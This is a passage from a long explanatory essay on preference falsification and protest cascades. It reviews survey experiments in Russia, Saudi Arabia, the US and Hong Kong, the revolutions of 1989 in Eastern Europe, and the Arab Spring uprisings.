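| June 2021 | Grudinin | 30% | 18% |
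| June 2022 | Putin | 84% | 63% |
| June 2022 | Castro | 54% | 40% |

If undercounting lowers every politician's figure by the same amount, researchers can correct for it by subtracting Castro's gap, the placebo, from Putin's. In March 2021 Castro's gap was 22 points and Putin's was 19 or 23, so fear would explain almost none of Putin's gap. In June 2022, four months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the same subtraction leaves about seven points. In a second version that year, which used everyday statements instead of other politicians, Castro's gap was slightly larger than Putin's.

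Frye and colleagues think Putin was probably about as popular as the polls suggested, but they can't be sure that list experiments undercount every politician's support equally. Navalny's figures are the best evidence that fear still mattered. The list estimate of his support was no lower than the estimate from direct questions, so if the list experiment undercounted him too, his real support was higher than Russians admitted. Other researchers' list experiments have also tended to find more dishonesty about voting for Putin than Frye and colleagues found about supporting him. No list experiment can include people who refuse to be interviewed, and in June 2022 only 43% of those approached took part.

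The method may be more reliable for tracking change. Both the direct and the list estimates of Putin's support increased by at least 15 points in a year, so if undercounting stayed constant, his support really rose after the invasion.

### Correcting beliefs in Saudi Arabia

Pluralistic ignorance is easier to test than fear, because researchers can compare what people think with what others believe they think, and then tell participants the truth. Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020) did this in *Misperceived Social Norms* with 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh. The men came to a hotel in October 2017 in groups of about 30 from the same area, and on average each knew 15 of the others. Answering anonymously on their phones, 87% agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. On average, the men guessed that 63% of their group had agreed, and 72% of them guessed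 too low.

The researchers then showed half of the men, chosen at random, the true figure for their group. Every man chose between a $5 gift card and a service that would send his wife job advertisements. Among men who had not seen the figure, 23.5% chose the service, compared with 32.0% of those who had. The increase came from men whose guesses had been correct or too low. In that group, the share choosing the service rose from 21% to 34%. Among men who had guessed too high, the share fell slightly, but the drop could easily be chance.

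Three to five months later, the researchers collected answers by phone that they could match to 381 of the men.

| Outcome after three to five months | Men not shown the figure | Men shown the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Wife had applied for a job outside the home | 5.8% | 16.2% |
| Wife had been to an interview for one | 1.1% | 5.8% |
| Wife worked outside the home | 7.4% | 9.4% |
| Would sign his wife up for driving lessons | 65% | 76% |
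| Average guess of neighbours' support for women working | 44% | 57% |

The difference in employment could be due to chance, but the other differences were statistically significant. The husbands reported these outcomes themselves, and the researchers can't separate the lasting effect of the information from that of the job service.

Telling women about men's support also had an effect. A survey company offered about 300 female applicants a day's work, either phoning people from home or interviewing them in shopping malls for 20% more pay. It told some of the women that 82% of young married men in a national survey supported women working outside the home. This raised the share choosing the malls from 18% to about 33%, and the share who turned up to work there from 15% to about 26%.

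The 82% figure seems to reflect sincere opinion. Half of the roughly 1,500 men in the national survey answered through a list experiment instead, which put support at 80%. Any undercounting would have lowered that estimate. The misperception may also have existed for years, since another survey found 79% support among men of this age in 2010–11. Men who rarely discussed the subject with male friends and relatives misjudged others' views most. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers*, a survey of students at King Saud University in Riyadh, largely confirmed that Saudis underestimate support for women working, but found markedly different patterns on questions about how a mother's job affects her family.

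These men received the information privately, which would not have been enough to start the strike in the earlier example of the ten colleagues, because a strike fails unless others join at the same time. A man can let his wife apply for a job without anyone else acting, as long as he believes that few neighbours will think less of him. Hidden agreement of this kind may therefore be easier to turn into action than hidden opposition to a government. The study did not test whether one family's decision led others to follow, so it is evidence only for the first step of a cascade.

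### What people will do in public

News about an election can have a similar effect on views that many people regard as shameful. For *From Extreme to Mainstream* (2020), Bursztyn, Egorov and Fiorin recruited 1,600 people from the Pittsburgh area in 2018. They told half of the participants that Donald Trump had won the metropolitan area in the 2016 presidential election, and the other half that Hillary Clinton had won the county that contains the city. Both statements were true. They then offered each participant an extra dollar to authorise a donation, at no personal cost, to a group that campaigns to reduce immigration. The group's founder had written in favour of keeping a European-American majority.

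Some participants read that their choices would stay anonymous, while others read that other local participants would be able to see their individual decisions on a website. Among those who had read about Clinton's victory, 30% authorised the donation in private and 20% when they expected others to see it. Among those who had read about Trump's victory, 31% authorised it in private and 33% in public. The news about Trump had no detectable effect on private choices, but it removed people's reluctance to authorise the donation publicly.

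This is close to what Kuran's model predicts when expectations change but private preferences do not. People who had read about Clinton estimated, on average, that 43% of local voters held anti-immigrant views, while those who had read about Trump estimated 50%. A difference of seven or eight points in perceived support went with a 13-point difference in public behaviour. Both groups had read true statements, so anyone who can choose which true figure people see has some influence over how they behave in public.

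The main experiment doesn't show whether the news about Trump emboldened people or the news about Clinton silenced them. A smaller online experiment, run just before and after the 2016 election, points to the first explanation. The Pittsburgh study also doesn't show how long the effect lasted, because each person took only one survey and chose soon after reading the fact.

Observers were also more lenient when a view seemed popular. In a second experiment, about 1,800 Democrats each divided two dollars between themselves and someone who had authorised the donation. They gave more to a person who had authorised it publicly in an area Trump had won than in one Clinton had won. For private donations, the area made little difference. Bursztyn and colleagues argue that people judged the public donor in a Trump area less harshly because that person might only have been conforming. If so, people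 face less disapproval for expressing a view that seems to be gaining ground, which encourages more people to express it.

### When a larger crowd keeps people at home

Learning that others agree is different from learning that they are about to act. In *Protests as Strategic Games*, Cantoni, Yang and colleagues (2019) tested how the second kind of information affected students at a Hong Kong university before the annual democracy march of 1 July 2016. A week before the march, the students reported whether they planned to go and guessed what percentage of the other students in the study planned to. The true figure was 17%. The average guess was close, but individual guesses varied widely.

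The day before the march, the researchers told a random two thirds of the students the true figure. Two weeks after the march, they asked who had gone, and 1,234 students completed all three stages. After learning the figure, students who had guessed too low raised their estimates of turnout and became less likely to march, while those who had guessed too high lowered their estimates and became more likely to march.

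Both effects were statistically significant, but only 3% of the students marched, or about 37 people, so the direction of the result depends on the choices of a few dozen people. The students also reported their own attendance. Cantoni and colleagues used list experiments to check whether the students were honest about politics, and found no significant concealment of their views on independence or the Chinese Communist Party. However, 22% admitted to supporting violence in pursuit of political rights when asked directly, while the list estimate was 39%. The students evidently hid some opinions, but probably not attendance at a peaceful march.

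A student who learns that more classmates are going might stay home for several reasons. She may feel that the march no longer needs her. She may fear a crackdown, which the students thought was more likely at a larger protest. Or she may want to show her commitment, and going to a small march shows it better. The researchers found some support for each explanation. For example, the more public-spirited students were, the more likely they were to march, and students who marched after learning that turnout would be lower than they had expected had more radical friends than other marchers did.

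Granovetter's and Kuran's models assume that participation encourages more participation, so Granovetter's curve F always rises. If each additional marcher discourages others, the curve slopes downwards. A small increase in turnout then shrinks in the next round, and no cascade can start there.

Both forces may operate in the same crowd. Suppose that each person joins once turnout is high enough to be safe, but stays at home once it seems high enough to succeed without them. If F(r) is the share of the population who feel safe at current turnout r, and H(r) is the share who feel safe but unneeded, turnout in the next round is F(r) − H(r). As an illustration, suppose that at 40% turnout, F(r) is 60% and H(r) is 20%. Turnout stays at 40%, whereas under Granovetter's rule it would grow to 60%. A movement that advertised its size could therefore lose some of the supporters it was trying to encourage.

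The Hong Kong result doesn't show that protests generally discourage further protest. Cantoni and colleagues cite a study of Chilean students who were more likely to protest when their peers did, although part of that effect could come from students learning about the cause or the time and place. They expect discouragement mainly in long-running movements and under partly democratic governments, where people can wait for the next march. Encouragement may be stronger in a single confrontation that will end with either the ruler or the movement defeated. Theories of preference cascades mostly try to explain such confrontations, so the result limits where their assumption holds but doesn't refute it for those cases.

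### Can anyone forecast a collapse?

In *The Inevitability of Future Revolutionary Surprises*, Kuran (1995) argued that revolutions will continue to surprise people even though researchers can identify vulnerable countries. In February 2011, during the Arab uprisings, he warned again in Project Syndicate's *The Politics of Revolutionary Surprise* that unforeseen uprisings can happen wherever repression stops people from expressing their political preferences openly.

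Some measurable characteristics help identify vulnerable countries. For example, regimes that are neither fully democratic nor fully autocratic are more prone to mass unrest and coups than those at either extreme. But such characteristics explain very little of the variation in when and where unrest occurs.

Revolutions are also hard to forecast because they are so rare that even a seemingly accurate warning system can give mostly false alarms. Suppose that two out of 100 vulnerable countries will have a revolution this year, and that a system catches 90% of revolutions but gives a false alarm in 10% of the other countries. On average, it would correctly warn about 1.8 countries and wrongly warn about 9.8, so about 85% of its warnings would be false.

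Better surveys would be of limited help in predicting collapse. In the threshold model of Ishikawa and Fontanari, two extra percentage points of committed activists were enough to turn a stalled movement into a unanimous one. A list experiment with a margin of error of ten points could not detect that increase. The margin shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so reducing it to one point would take 100 times as many people, or 160,000 instead of 1,600. Even then, the survey would measure only what people privately want. A forecaster would also need to know their thresholds, as would an AI system that could read private opinion accurately.

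A credible forecast could also change the outcome it predicts. If an official agency announced that a government was about to fall, opponents might grow bolder, and the government might arrest them sooner.

One way around these problems would be to look for a pattern that appears before any collapse, without measuring anyone's threshold. *Regime change in a model for political opinion dynamics* (Jochim and Bornholdt, 2026) proposes such an early-warning measure. In its simulation, 2,500 individuals on a grid can copy a neighbour's opinion. They are more likely to adopt an opinion the more widespread it already is, but they never return to one they have held before. New opinions occasionally appear and slowly reduce support for the dominant one, until one of them suddenly takes over.

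The measure is called fragmentation, or the effective number of groups:

Φ = 1/Σp²,

where p is each group's share of the population and the sum covers all groups. If everyone agrees, Φ is 1. If one opinion has 90% support and ten others have 1% each, Φ is about 1.2. If the dominant opinion falls to 50% and the ten others rise to 5% each, Φ is about 3.6, although no challenger looks strong. In the simulation, Φ rises well before the share of the opinion that eventually wins.

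Jochim and Bornholdt have shown the warning measure working only in their simulation. They also compare the model with historical records, including internal wars in China from 221 BC to 1929 and deadly riots in the United States from 1780 to 2010. In both countries, violent events clustered in time and accelerated towards each peak, as changes of opinion do in the model. The decline after a peak matched the model in China but not in the United States, and clustering in the European records was weak or absent. These comparisons don't test the warning measure, because the records count violent events and don't measure how many people held each opinion. Violence is also an imperfect sign of regime change, since some governments fall peacefully and others survive long periods of unrest.

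Applying the measure to a real country would raise further problems. In the simulation a new opinion always takes over eventually, so it has no equivalent of a country that stays divided for decades without collapsing. Political scientists use the same formula to count the effective number of parties, and a stable democracy with five equally popular parties has a Φ of 5. The simulated individuals also never hide what they think. In Havel's city, where every shop displays the same poster, Φ calculated from public behaviour would stay at 1 until the first posters came down.

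## Eastern Europe in 1989

Communist rule collapsed in Czechoslovakia in November 1989, and Prague's greengrocers could take down their party posters. By then, communist rule had given way in Poland and Hungary and was failing in East Germany. Romania's dictator fell in December. The historian Timothy Garton Ash joked at the time that the change had taken ten years in Poland, ten months in Hungary, ten weeks in East Germany and ten days in Czechoslovakia. The periods are not directly comparable, because the Polish figure includes years of organising and the Czechoslovak figure covers only the open crisis.

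| Country | Years of preparation | Open crisis | Length of crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland | Workers found the Solidarity union in 1980; martial law from December 1981; new strikes in 1988 | Talks with the opposition open on 6 February 1989; election on 4 June; non-communist prime minister on 24 August | 28 weeks |
| Hungary | Private business spreads during the 1980s; the party replaces its leader in May 1988 | Talks with the opposition open in June 1989; the ruling party dissolves itself on 7 October | about 17 weeks |
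| East Germany | Young people's private support for the system falls from about 1985 | Leipzig demonstrations begin on 4 September 1989; the party leader resigns on 18 October; the Berlin Wall opens on 9 November | 9 weeks |
| Czechoslovakia | The dissident group Charter 77 forms in 1977 | Police beat student marchers on 17 November 1989; a government with a non-communist majority takes office on 10 December | 3 weeks |
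| Romania | Severe austerity during the 1980s | A crowd gathers in Timișoara on 15 December 1989; President Nicolae Ceaușescu flees the capital on 22 December | 1 week |

The crises got shorter partly because people could see what had happened elsewhere. From 11 September, Hungary let East Germans cross its border into Austria, and the exodus helped start the crisis in East Germany. Kotkin and Gross, in *Uncivil Society*, trace part of the Czechoslovak movement to East German events, such as the occupation of West Germany's embassy in Prague by East Germans trying to emigrate. The five collapses are therefore not independent tests of any theory.

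Hardly anyone expected the revolutions of 1989. A week before the crisis in Prague, the Charter 77 activist Jan Urban suggested contesting the elections due in 1991, and his friends laughed at him. Kuran's *Now out of Never* cites a poll of East Germans taken a few months after the Wall opened, in which 76% said the revolution had completely surprised them and only 5% said they had expected it. West Germans were a little more hopeful. Scheuch's *Survey Results on German Reunification (1951–89)* reports that 23% of them thought in 1989 that the two German states would probably or certainly unite in the foreseeable future, up from 7% in 1983.

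### Leipzig's Monday demonstrations

A small congregation had met for peace prayers at St Nicholas Church in Leipzig every Monday since the early 1980s. On 4 September 1989, according to the Deutschlandmuseum's *The SED hates Mondays!*, about 1,200 people gathered there with banners calling for an open country with free people. *Why Did the East Germans Rebel?* (Lohmann, 1997) dates the first of thirteen consecutive Monday marches to three weeks later.

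| Monday in 1989 | Usual estimates of the crowd |
|---|---|
| 4 September | 1,200 |
| 25 September | 5,000 to 8,000 |
| 2 October | 10,000 to 20,000 |
| 9 October | 70,000 |
| 16 October | 120,000 |
| 23 October | 250,000 to 300,000 |
| 30 October | about 300,000 |
| 6 November | 300,000 to 500,000 |

Nobody counted these crowds, and most of the figures are rounded guesses by police, reporters and participants that histories repeat with variations. Leipzig had about 530,000 inhabitants, so even 300,000 marchers would equal more than half the city's population, although some came from elsewhere. Dale says in *Who were 'the people'?* that no accurate total exists for protests across East Germany, and cites an estimate of over five million participants.

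The crowd estimates are too imprecise to show whether the Leipzig demonstrations were still growing after 23 October, but errors in them can't account for the earlier growth. Turnout rose about tenfold in the two weeks to 9 October and about fourfold in the next two. A threshold model produces this pattern of acceleration followed by levelling off, but so does almost any process that spreads through a limited population.

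On 9 October many marchers in Leipzig thought they might be shot. East Germany's leaders had publicly backed the Chinese government after its troops killed protesters around Tiananmen Square in June. Three days before the march, a Leipzig newspaper had printed a letter from a militia commander who promised to defend socialism with weapons if necessary. Thousands of police, soldiers and militiamen were waiting in the city. Ivanes's *Streets and Crowds in (Post-) Communist Romania* describes the Leipzig marches as almost fashionable and free of any sense of great danger, which may be fair for November but not for 9 October.

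In the afternoon the conductor Kurt Masur and five other local figures, three of them party secretaries, appealed for calm over the city's loudspeakers. The crowd that evening was far larger than the security forces had planned for. Helmut Hackenberg, the acting party chief in Leipzig, telephoned Egon Krenz, a senior member of the leadership in Berlin, who said he would call back. Before Krenz did, Hackenberg told the forces to act only in self-defence, and the crowd marched around the city's ring road. Ivanes repeats a claim that officials such as Krenz disobeyed an order from the country's leader, Erich Honecker, to shoot. Honecker had wanted the demonstrations stopped, but historians have found no written order to open fire, and it was Leipzig officials who let the march go ahead.

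The next day, West German television broadcast secretly filmed footage of the march, which many East Germans saw. They now knew that tens of thousands of people had marched without being shot, and could assume their neighbours knew too.

Lohmann (1994), in *The Dynamics of Informational Cascades*, studied 42 Monday demonstrations in Leipzig between 1989 and 1991 and treated turnout as a signal. In this account, each citizen has some experience of how bad the government is but doesn't know how typical that experience is. Marching takes effort and carries risk, so each person who marches reveals a little of what they know. Others compare the turnout with what they expected. If they expected 20,000 people and 70,000 come, they conclude that the government is worse than they had thought, and more of them march the following week. If they expected 150,000 and 120,000 come, the turnout counts against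 the movement, even though it is larger than 70,000. (The expected numbers are hypothetical.) Known radicals reveal little by marching, because they would oppose almost any government, so the movement depends on people with moderate views.

Lohmann calls this an informational cascade, but unlike the copying in the earlier example of Ann, Bob and Carol, the Leipzig crowds revealed hidden information. Kuran's model fits the growth in October equally well. Lohmann's account also covers the later decline, which it attributes to the marches having less and less left to reveal. But by then the border was open and free elections were coming, so people may have stayed at home because they had got what they wanted.

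### What East Germans privately thought

Kuran argued that most East Europeans had disliked their governments for years. Some of the evidence came from surveys that asked East European travellers in the West how they would vote in a free election. At most a tenth chose Communist parties. Travellers could answer more safely abroad than at home, but the people these governments allowed to travel were not a typical sample, and the surveys did not include East Germans.

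East Germany had better evidence, which its government kept secret. From 1966, the Central Institute for Youth Research in Leipzig carried out more than 400 studies of pupils, apprentices, young workers and students. After the revolution, its director, Friedrich, published some of the political results in *Aus Politik und Zeitgeschichte* (1990).

| Measure | Mid-1980s | 1988 | 1989 |
|---|---|---|---|
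| Apprentices fully convinced that socialism would prevail worldwide | 50% (1984) | 10% (May) | 3% (October) |
| Students fully convinced of this | 68% (1983) | no figure | 15% (May) |
| Apprentices strongly attached to East Germany | 51% (1985) | 18% (October) | no figure |
| Students strongly attached to East Germany | 70% (1985) | 52% (May) | 34% (February) |
| Young party members who identified strongly with the party | 81% (1986) | no figure | 48% (spring) |

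The samples were not representative, and young people may simply have become more willing to criticise the state on a questionnaire. Respondents answered anonymously in groups, and Friedrich had no doubt that the results were credible. The answers about religion are a rough check, because the state discouraged religion too. If students had merely grown bolder, more of them should have admitted to being religious, but the share who said they were fell from 10% in 1983 to 6% in 1989. Much of the political change was therefore probably real.

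If so, private opinion among young East Germans changed over about four years, while the public change of sides took about six weeks. Duffy and Lafky found a similar difference in the laboratory. In East Germany, anyone with access to the surveys could have seen private opinion changing as it happened. Officials of the state youth organisation used the surveys in a report on the mood of young people (Aurich, Poßner and Schulz, 1989, *Einschätzung der politischen Lage unter der Jugend der DDR*) and gave Krenz a draft on 3 October. Ordinary citizens couldn't see the results and had to judge the public mood from marches and gossip.

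The revolution then changed private opinion further. Among Leipzig tenth-graders, 49% rejected the way the state used its power in 1988, and 85% did at the end of October 1989. In another series, the share of pupils who felt fully like citizens of East Germany rose from 56% in March 1989 to 72% in November, then dropped to 44% by February 1990. The researchers changed the answer scale after March, but this does not affect the later drop. Many young people apparently hoped to reform East Germany in November but had given up on it by February. A September poll could have measured their discontent accurately without predicting where it would lead.

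### Who marched, and why

Opp, Voss and Gern (1995), in *Origins of a Spontaneous Revolution*, studied why people had taken part. They surveyed a representative sample of 1,300 Leipzig residents in November and December 1990, and also interviewed 209 members of opposition groups. They concluded that political discontent had mattered more than economic discontent, and that no group had organised the gathering of 9 October. Dale, in *East Germany 1989*, reports their finding that opposition groups did very little to get other people to protest.

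Many respondents said they had believed their own participation would make a difference. Opp and colleagues used this to solve the *free-rider problem*, which is that a person can enjoy the benefits of a successful revolt without sharing its risks, so staying home seems sensible. In their view, people protest because they overestimate their own influence.

Lohmann objects that the respondents already knew the protests had succeeded, and might have given different answers if the revolution had failed. The survey also couldn't show that they had overestimated their influence, because it had no measure of what that influence really was. To show that the theory doesn't need such a mistake, Lohmann imagines ten people whose revolt succeeds if at least three take part. Success is worth 1 to each of them, and each person's cost of joining is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. A person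 joins if the cost is lower than the chance that exactly two of the other nine will join, since only then does that person's choice decide the outcome. If everyone joins with probability C, then in equilibrium

36C²(1 − C)⁷ = C.

The solutions are 0, 3.6% and 28.2%, and the revolt's chances of success are respectively zero, about 0.5% and 57%. The people and their costs are the same in each case, so people with accurate beliefs may revolt or stay at home, depending on what they expect of each other.

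If people overestimate their influence by 10%, the highest solution rises to 29.7% and the middle one falls to 3.2%. Lohmann counts the fall against Opp's theory, because greater confidence goes with less participation. However, if people expect others to behave as they did last time, the middle solution is a tipping point, and lowering it makes a revolt easier to start. In that case the example partly supports Opp. The example also doesn't explain a crowd of 70,000, in which one person has almost no chance of deciding the outcome. Lohmann accepts that turnout on this scale is a challenge for such models. Opp replied that the survey revealed more about protesters' actual attitudes than a formal model with unrealistic assumptions.

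The evidence on who marched is also mixed. East Germany's best-known dissidents were writers, scientists, doctors and pastors, but Opp and colleagues found that university graduates had demonstrated less often than other people. In a survey of about 5,000 Leipzig demonstrators, 17% to 33% were graduates or professionals, depending on the date. Dale suggests that graduates and professionals may have been more willing to return the questionnaires. He estimates that members of the new opposition groups made up only 2% to 5% of the crowds.

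Dale also describes how colleagues discussed politics at work and then walked to the demonstrations together. This could help explain how so many people marched without an organiser. As in Chwe's networks, before any of them took the risk, members of a work team could tell each other they were willing to go.

### Gorbachev and the economy

The cascade model doesn't explain why hidden opposition came into the open in 1989 rather than years earlier. The strongest candidate is a change in Soviet policy. Soviet tanks had helped crush a revolt by half a million East Germans in June 1953. Soviet forces put down the Hungarian revolution in 1956 and led the invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968. After that, anyone thinking of revolt had to reckon with the Soviet army as well as the local police. Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in 1985, withdrew this military support for the regimes. He told the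 United Nations in December 1988 that every nation was free to choose its own system, and he did not intervene when Poland appointed a non-communist prime minister the following August.

In Kuran's terms, Gorbachev reduced the likely punishment for opposition across the region, which lowered people's thresholds for joining it. This explains why governments with very different economies and leaders all fell within months of each other. Their fall resembles Weber's example of people opening umbrellas when it rains as much as it resembles a cascade, since everyone was responding to the same drop in risk.

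Gorbachev also made criticism easier to express. Friedrich reports that at the end of 1988, 83% of young East Germans said they liked him, including 90% of young party members. Someone who called for reform could quote the leader of the Soviet Union, and Honecker's government could hardly treat that as treason. Still, Soviet policy had been changing for several years by October 1989, so it can't explain why the Leipzig crowd grew tenfold in two weeks. Soviet policy was probably necessary for the revolutions, but the model better explains their speed.

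The other background cause is economic. In *What happened in Eastern Europe*, Chirot (1990) calls economic failure the most visible reason for the collapse, though not the only one. None of these countries' economies had fallen to the level of Ethiopia's or Burma's, and those of Hungary, Czechoslovakia and East Germany were failures only by comparison with the richest capitalist countries. East Germans could make that comparison by watching West German television, which more than half of the apprentices surveyed were watching daily by 1988.

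Economic failure also weakened the governments directly. Kotkin and Gross describe communist leaders who borrowed from the West to buy consumer goods, couldn't repay the loans in hard currency and then borrowed more. By 1989 they had little money left to buy loyalty with. But the economies had been in trouble for a decade, and Romanians, who suffered the worst shortages, were the last of the five to revolt, so poverty doesn't explain the timing well. It may have mattered more by weakening officials' confidence than by angering the crowds.

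### Collapse from within

Kotkin and Gross think historians are wrong to credit the revolutions to "civil society", meaning independent groups of citizens that stood up to the state. Poland had such a society. Solidarity had ten million members at its height, and the Catholic Church gave the opposition places to meet. Elsewhere there was almost nothing like it. At the start of 1989, Czechoslovakia's security service counted no more than 500 active dissidents, with a core of about 60. New Forum, the largest of East Germany's new opposition groups, appeared only in September. More than 200,000 people eventually signed its appeal, but Kotkin and Gross argue that it had little influence on events. In Hungary, reformers inside the ruling party helped build up the opposition they then negotiated with.

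Kotkin and Gross argue that the organised society was the establishment. Officials, officers and other privileged people, together with their families, made up about 5% to 7% of the population. They controlled property, communications and the police, but could not correct their own mistakes. Superiors promoted obedient people over able ones, and subordinates reported what their superiors wanted to hear. Because the state claimed to run everything, a strike or a banned play became a challenge to the whole system. When Moscow changed the rules, some establishments gave in. Others refused and became vulnerable to what Kotkin and Gross call a political bank run, in which people abandon the government because they see others abandoning it.

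Friedrich's figures support part of this argument, since even young party members were losing faith before the demonstrations began. The argument also overlaps with the cascade model, because a bank run is itself a cascade, and Kotkin and Gross write of a "cascade of activism" among people who had previously done nothing. They add that the bank was already insolvent, whereas in Kuran's model a run can also bring down a government that might have lasted for years.

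Critics accept some of the book's history but not its conclusion. A review in The New York Review of Books praised its account of communism's failure but called its main argument "stridently revisionist". Curry, in *Before the Fall*, stresses the years of patient work by activists from Warsaw to Budapest. Dissidents in East Germany and Czechoslovakia were certainly too few to fill a square, but their number is a poor measure of their influence in a cascade. Activists restarted the Leipzig marches in September, when only about a thousand people would join them. Dale also found more support for New Forum among workers than Kotkin and Gross's account suggests. In October and November, the secret police warned in reports that its influence in factories was rising steeply, and some workers threatened to strike on its behalf.

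### Why only Romania's revolution was violent

On the day Poles voted Solidarity into parliament, Chinese troops were killing protesters in Beijing, and the Chinese government survived. A communist state could still stop a movement by force in 1989. Kuran's model shows how the expected punishment affects people's willingness to protest, but not whether a government will carry it out, which depended on rulers and the forces under them. Elster's *When Communism Dissolves* lists four options for rulers facing widespread discontent: reform, repression, inaction and pre-emption. Krenz, who replaced Honecker in October, hoped that opening the border would stop people from emigrating.

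Ivanes reports the political scientist Adam Przeworski's view that there was generally little bloodshed because party officials no longer believed their own rhetoric and so would not kill for it. The loss of Soviet backing probably mattered too, because a government that ordered its troops to shoot could no longer count on Soviet help if they refused.

In Romania, the party and Moscow had less power to restrain the leader, Nicolae Ceaușescu. He had removed reformers from the party, given his wife and son high office, and long kept his distance from Moscow. The revolution began when people gathered in Timișoara to prevent the eviction of László Tőkés, a Protestant pastor. Ceaușescu sent in the army, which fired on the crowds for several days. But more people joined, and by 20 December the soldiers were siding with the demonstrators. The next day Ceaușescu held a mass rally in Bucharest to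 show that he still had support, but people in the crowd began to boo during the live state television broadcast. Troops fired on protesters in the capital that night, but the army changed sides the following morning and Ceaușescu fled by helicopter.

Ivanes argues that hunger, cold and fear had made life so bad that Romanians would rather risk death than go on pretending. This fits Kuran's idea of integrity, but Romanians had been cold and hungry for years. The change was that they were now hearing about the other revolutions, and then about Timișoara, on the US-funded station Radio Free Europe. Ivanes estimates that at least 60% of the population listened to it regularly.

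Officially, 1,104 people died in Romania, most of them after Ceaușescu had fled, in confused fighting that investigators have never fully explained. Meanwhile, Ion Iliescu, a former senior party official, took power at the head of a new National Salvation Front. In a 1999 survey, 41% of Romanians called the events a revolution and 36% called them a coup. Ivanes thinks both descriptions are right, because the crowds removed Ceaușescu and a group of lesser party officials then took his place. No one has proved that these officials planned this with Moscow's approval. They didn't need a plot to benefit, because the crowds had no leaders of their own ready to govern and Iliescu's group controlled the television station.

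## The Arab Spring and later uprisings

On 17 December 2010 Mohamed Bouazizi, a street vendor in the inland Tunisian town of Sidi Bouzid, set himself on fire outside a government building to protest how a police officer had treated him. Hardly anyone expected the uprising that followed to become a revolution. Four weeks later President Zine el-Abidine Ben Ali fled the country after 23 years in power. President Hosni Mubarak of Egypt resigned four weeks after that, and by then protests had reached much of the Arab world.

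### From Sidi Bouzid to Tahrir Square

Tunisia's national newspapers ignored the protests until their last few days, so Barrie (2023) reconstructed their course in *The Process of Revolutionary Protest* from Facebook pages, reports by an opposition radio station and other sources. On the first day a crowd in Sidi Bouzid vowed to avenge Bouazizi. The next day, with encouragement from local trade unionists, protesters demanded jobs and called their rulers a gang of thieves. Activists falsely told journalists that Bouazizi was an unemployed graduate so that people would connect his self-immolation with the region's lack of work.

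For a week, protest stayed within the province apart from a few small gatherings. On 25 December a small demonstration took place in the capital, Tunis, and the leaders of the UGTT, the national trade union federation, denied any connection with it. Students joined the protests after schools and universities reopened in early January. On 8 and 9 January, police shot dead at least 18 people in the inland towns of Kasserine and Thala. The UGTT's leaders responded by calling regional general strikes, and crowds grew from hundreds to thousands and then tens of thousands. Barrie finds the chant "The people demand the fall of the regime" only after these killings. Mass demonstrations took place in several large cities on 12 and 13 January and in Tunis on 14 January, the day Ben Ali left.

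The Tunisian crowds grew slowly for more than three weeks and then very fast for five days. They had two obvious reasons to grow when they did, whereas the crowd in Granovetter's model can start growing faster without any new event.

Egypt's uprising was faster. It began on 25 January 2011, a public holiday honouring the police, when demonstrators briefly occupied Tahrir Square in Cairo. The political scientist Zachary Steinert-Threlkeld says in *Analysis of 14 million Arab Spring tweets reveals normal people drive* (2017) that the turnout surprised activists, bystanders and the state. The authorities assumed that only the Muslim Brotherhood could have raised such a crowd, and jailed many of its leaders, who had not backed the protests. On 28 January the government cut off the internet, but protesters overwhelmed the police that day and the army moved into the streets. Three days later the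 army announced that it would not use force against the people. Mubarak resigned on 11 February, and a council of generals took over.

### What one uprising taught the next country

Kuran suggested in 1998 that the fall of one Arab autocracy might encourage hidden dissidents in others. Shamaileh (2019), in *Never out of Now*, asks what people in other countries could have learned from Tunisia. They already knew that their rulers were corrupt and their police brutal. Support for democracy was high in the region before the revolution and changed little afterwards. By elimination, Shamaileh argues that people came to think their fellow citizens might be more willing to take risks than they had assumed, because Tunisians, who seemed similar to them, had faced the police.

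This change in expectations did not always lead to protest. In Sudan, researchers from the Arab Barometer, a series of opinion surveys, happened to interview people in December 2010 and again in March and April 2011. Among the respondents Shamaileh could compare, the share who rated the government's performance badly fell from 40% to 14%. Trust in other people and in civic groups rose. Shamaileh argues that the Sudanese now thought an uprising was more likely and feared what it would bring, because their civil war had ended only in 2005, and that people who had criticised the government in the hope of gradual reform therefore stopped.

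Fear of the police could also explain the change, but Sudanese respondents became more willing to answer sensitive questions about the government. In Saudi Arabia, where the state was cracking down on protesters, respondents became more likely to skip them, and nobody in the second survey rated the government badly. The Sudanese evidence is still thin, because it comes from about 300 people with little schooling and the measure of trust includes whether they felt safe in their own community, which is an indirect sign of whether they expected others to protest. But like the Hong Kong march experiment, it raises the possibility that news of other people's readiness to act can make some people less willing to join them. The effect may fade with time. Mass protests led to the removal of Sudan's president, Omar al-Bashir, and Algeria's, Abdelaziz Bouteflika, in 2019, when fewer young adults could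 remember their countries' civil wars.

The outcomes of the protests differed greatly between countries. In Bahrain, a Sunni royal family rules a mostly Shia population. Demonstrators occupied a roundabout in the capital in February 2011, and by some estimates their marches drew a larger share of the population than Egypt's did. The government offered talks, but in March it cleared the roundabout with the backing of troops from Saudi Arabia and other Gulf states. Bahrain's security forces included few Shia, so most members had little in common with the protesters.

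In Libya, part of the army changed sides within days of the first protests in February 2011, but its ruler, Muammar Gaddafi, kept enough loyal units to fight a civil war. Rebels defeated him with the help of NATO air strikes and killed him in October. In Syria, troops fired on the demonstrations that spread from the southern city of Daraa in March 2011. Many soldiers deserted, but the most important units stayed loyal to President Bashar al-Assad. The protests turned into a war, and he stayed in power for more than 13 years after it began.

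Protesters in all three countries had seen Ben Ali and Mubarak fall. Their rulers had seen it too, and could conclude that relying on an army that might refuse to shoot was dangerous. A successful revolution abroad can therefore raise both the turnout and the punishment that people expect. In Kuran's model, these have opposite effects on people's willingness to protest, so the model alone can't predict whether a cascade in the next country becomes more or less likely.

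### Who took part

*Explaining Divergent Revolutionary Coalitions* (Beissinger, Jamal and Mazur, 2015) used Arab Barometer surveys of about 1,200 people in Egypt in June 2011 and about 1,200 in Tunisia that October. Eight percent of Egyptian respondents and 16% of Tunisian respondents said they had protested against the president.

| | Egyptian protesters | All Egyptians | Tunisian protesters | All Tunisians |
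|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friends or acquaintances took part | 85% | 28% | 86% | 40% |
| Belonged to an association or union | 43% | 15% | 19% | 6% |
| Mainly followed events online | 14% | 2% | 36% | 14% |
| Mainly followed events on television | 81% | 95% | 61% | 82% |
| Had a middle-class occupation | 55% | 25% | 30% | 19% |
| Were aged 18 to 24 | 13% | 13% | 35% | 19% |

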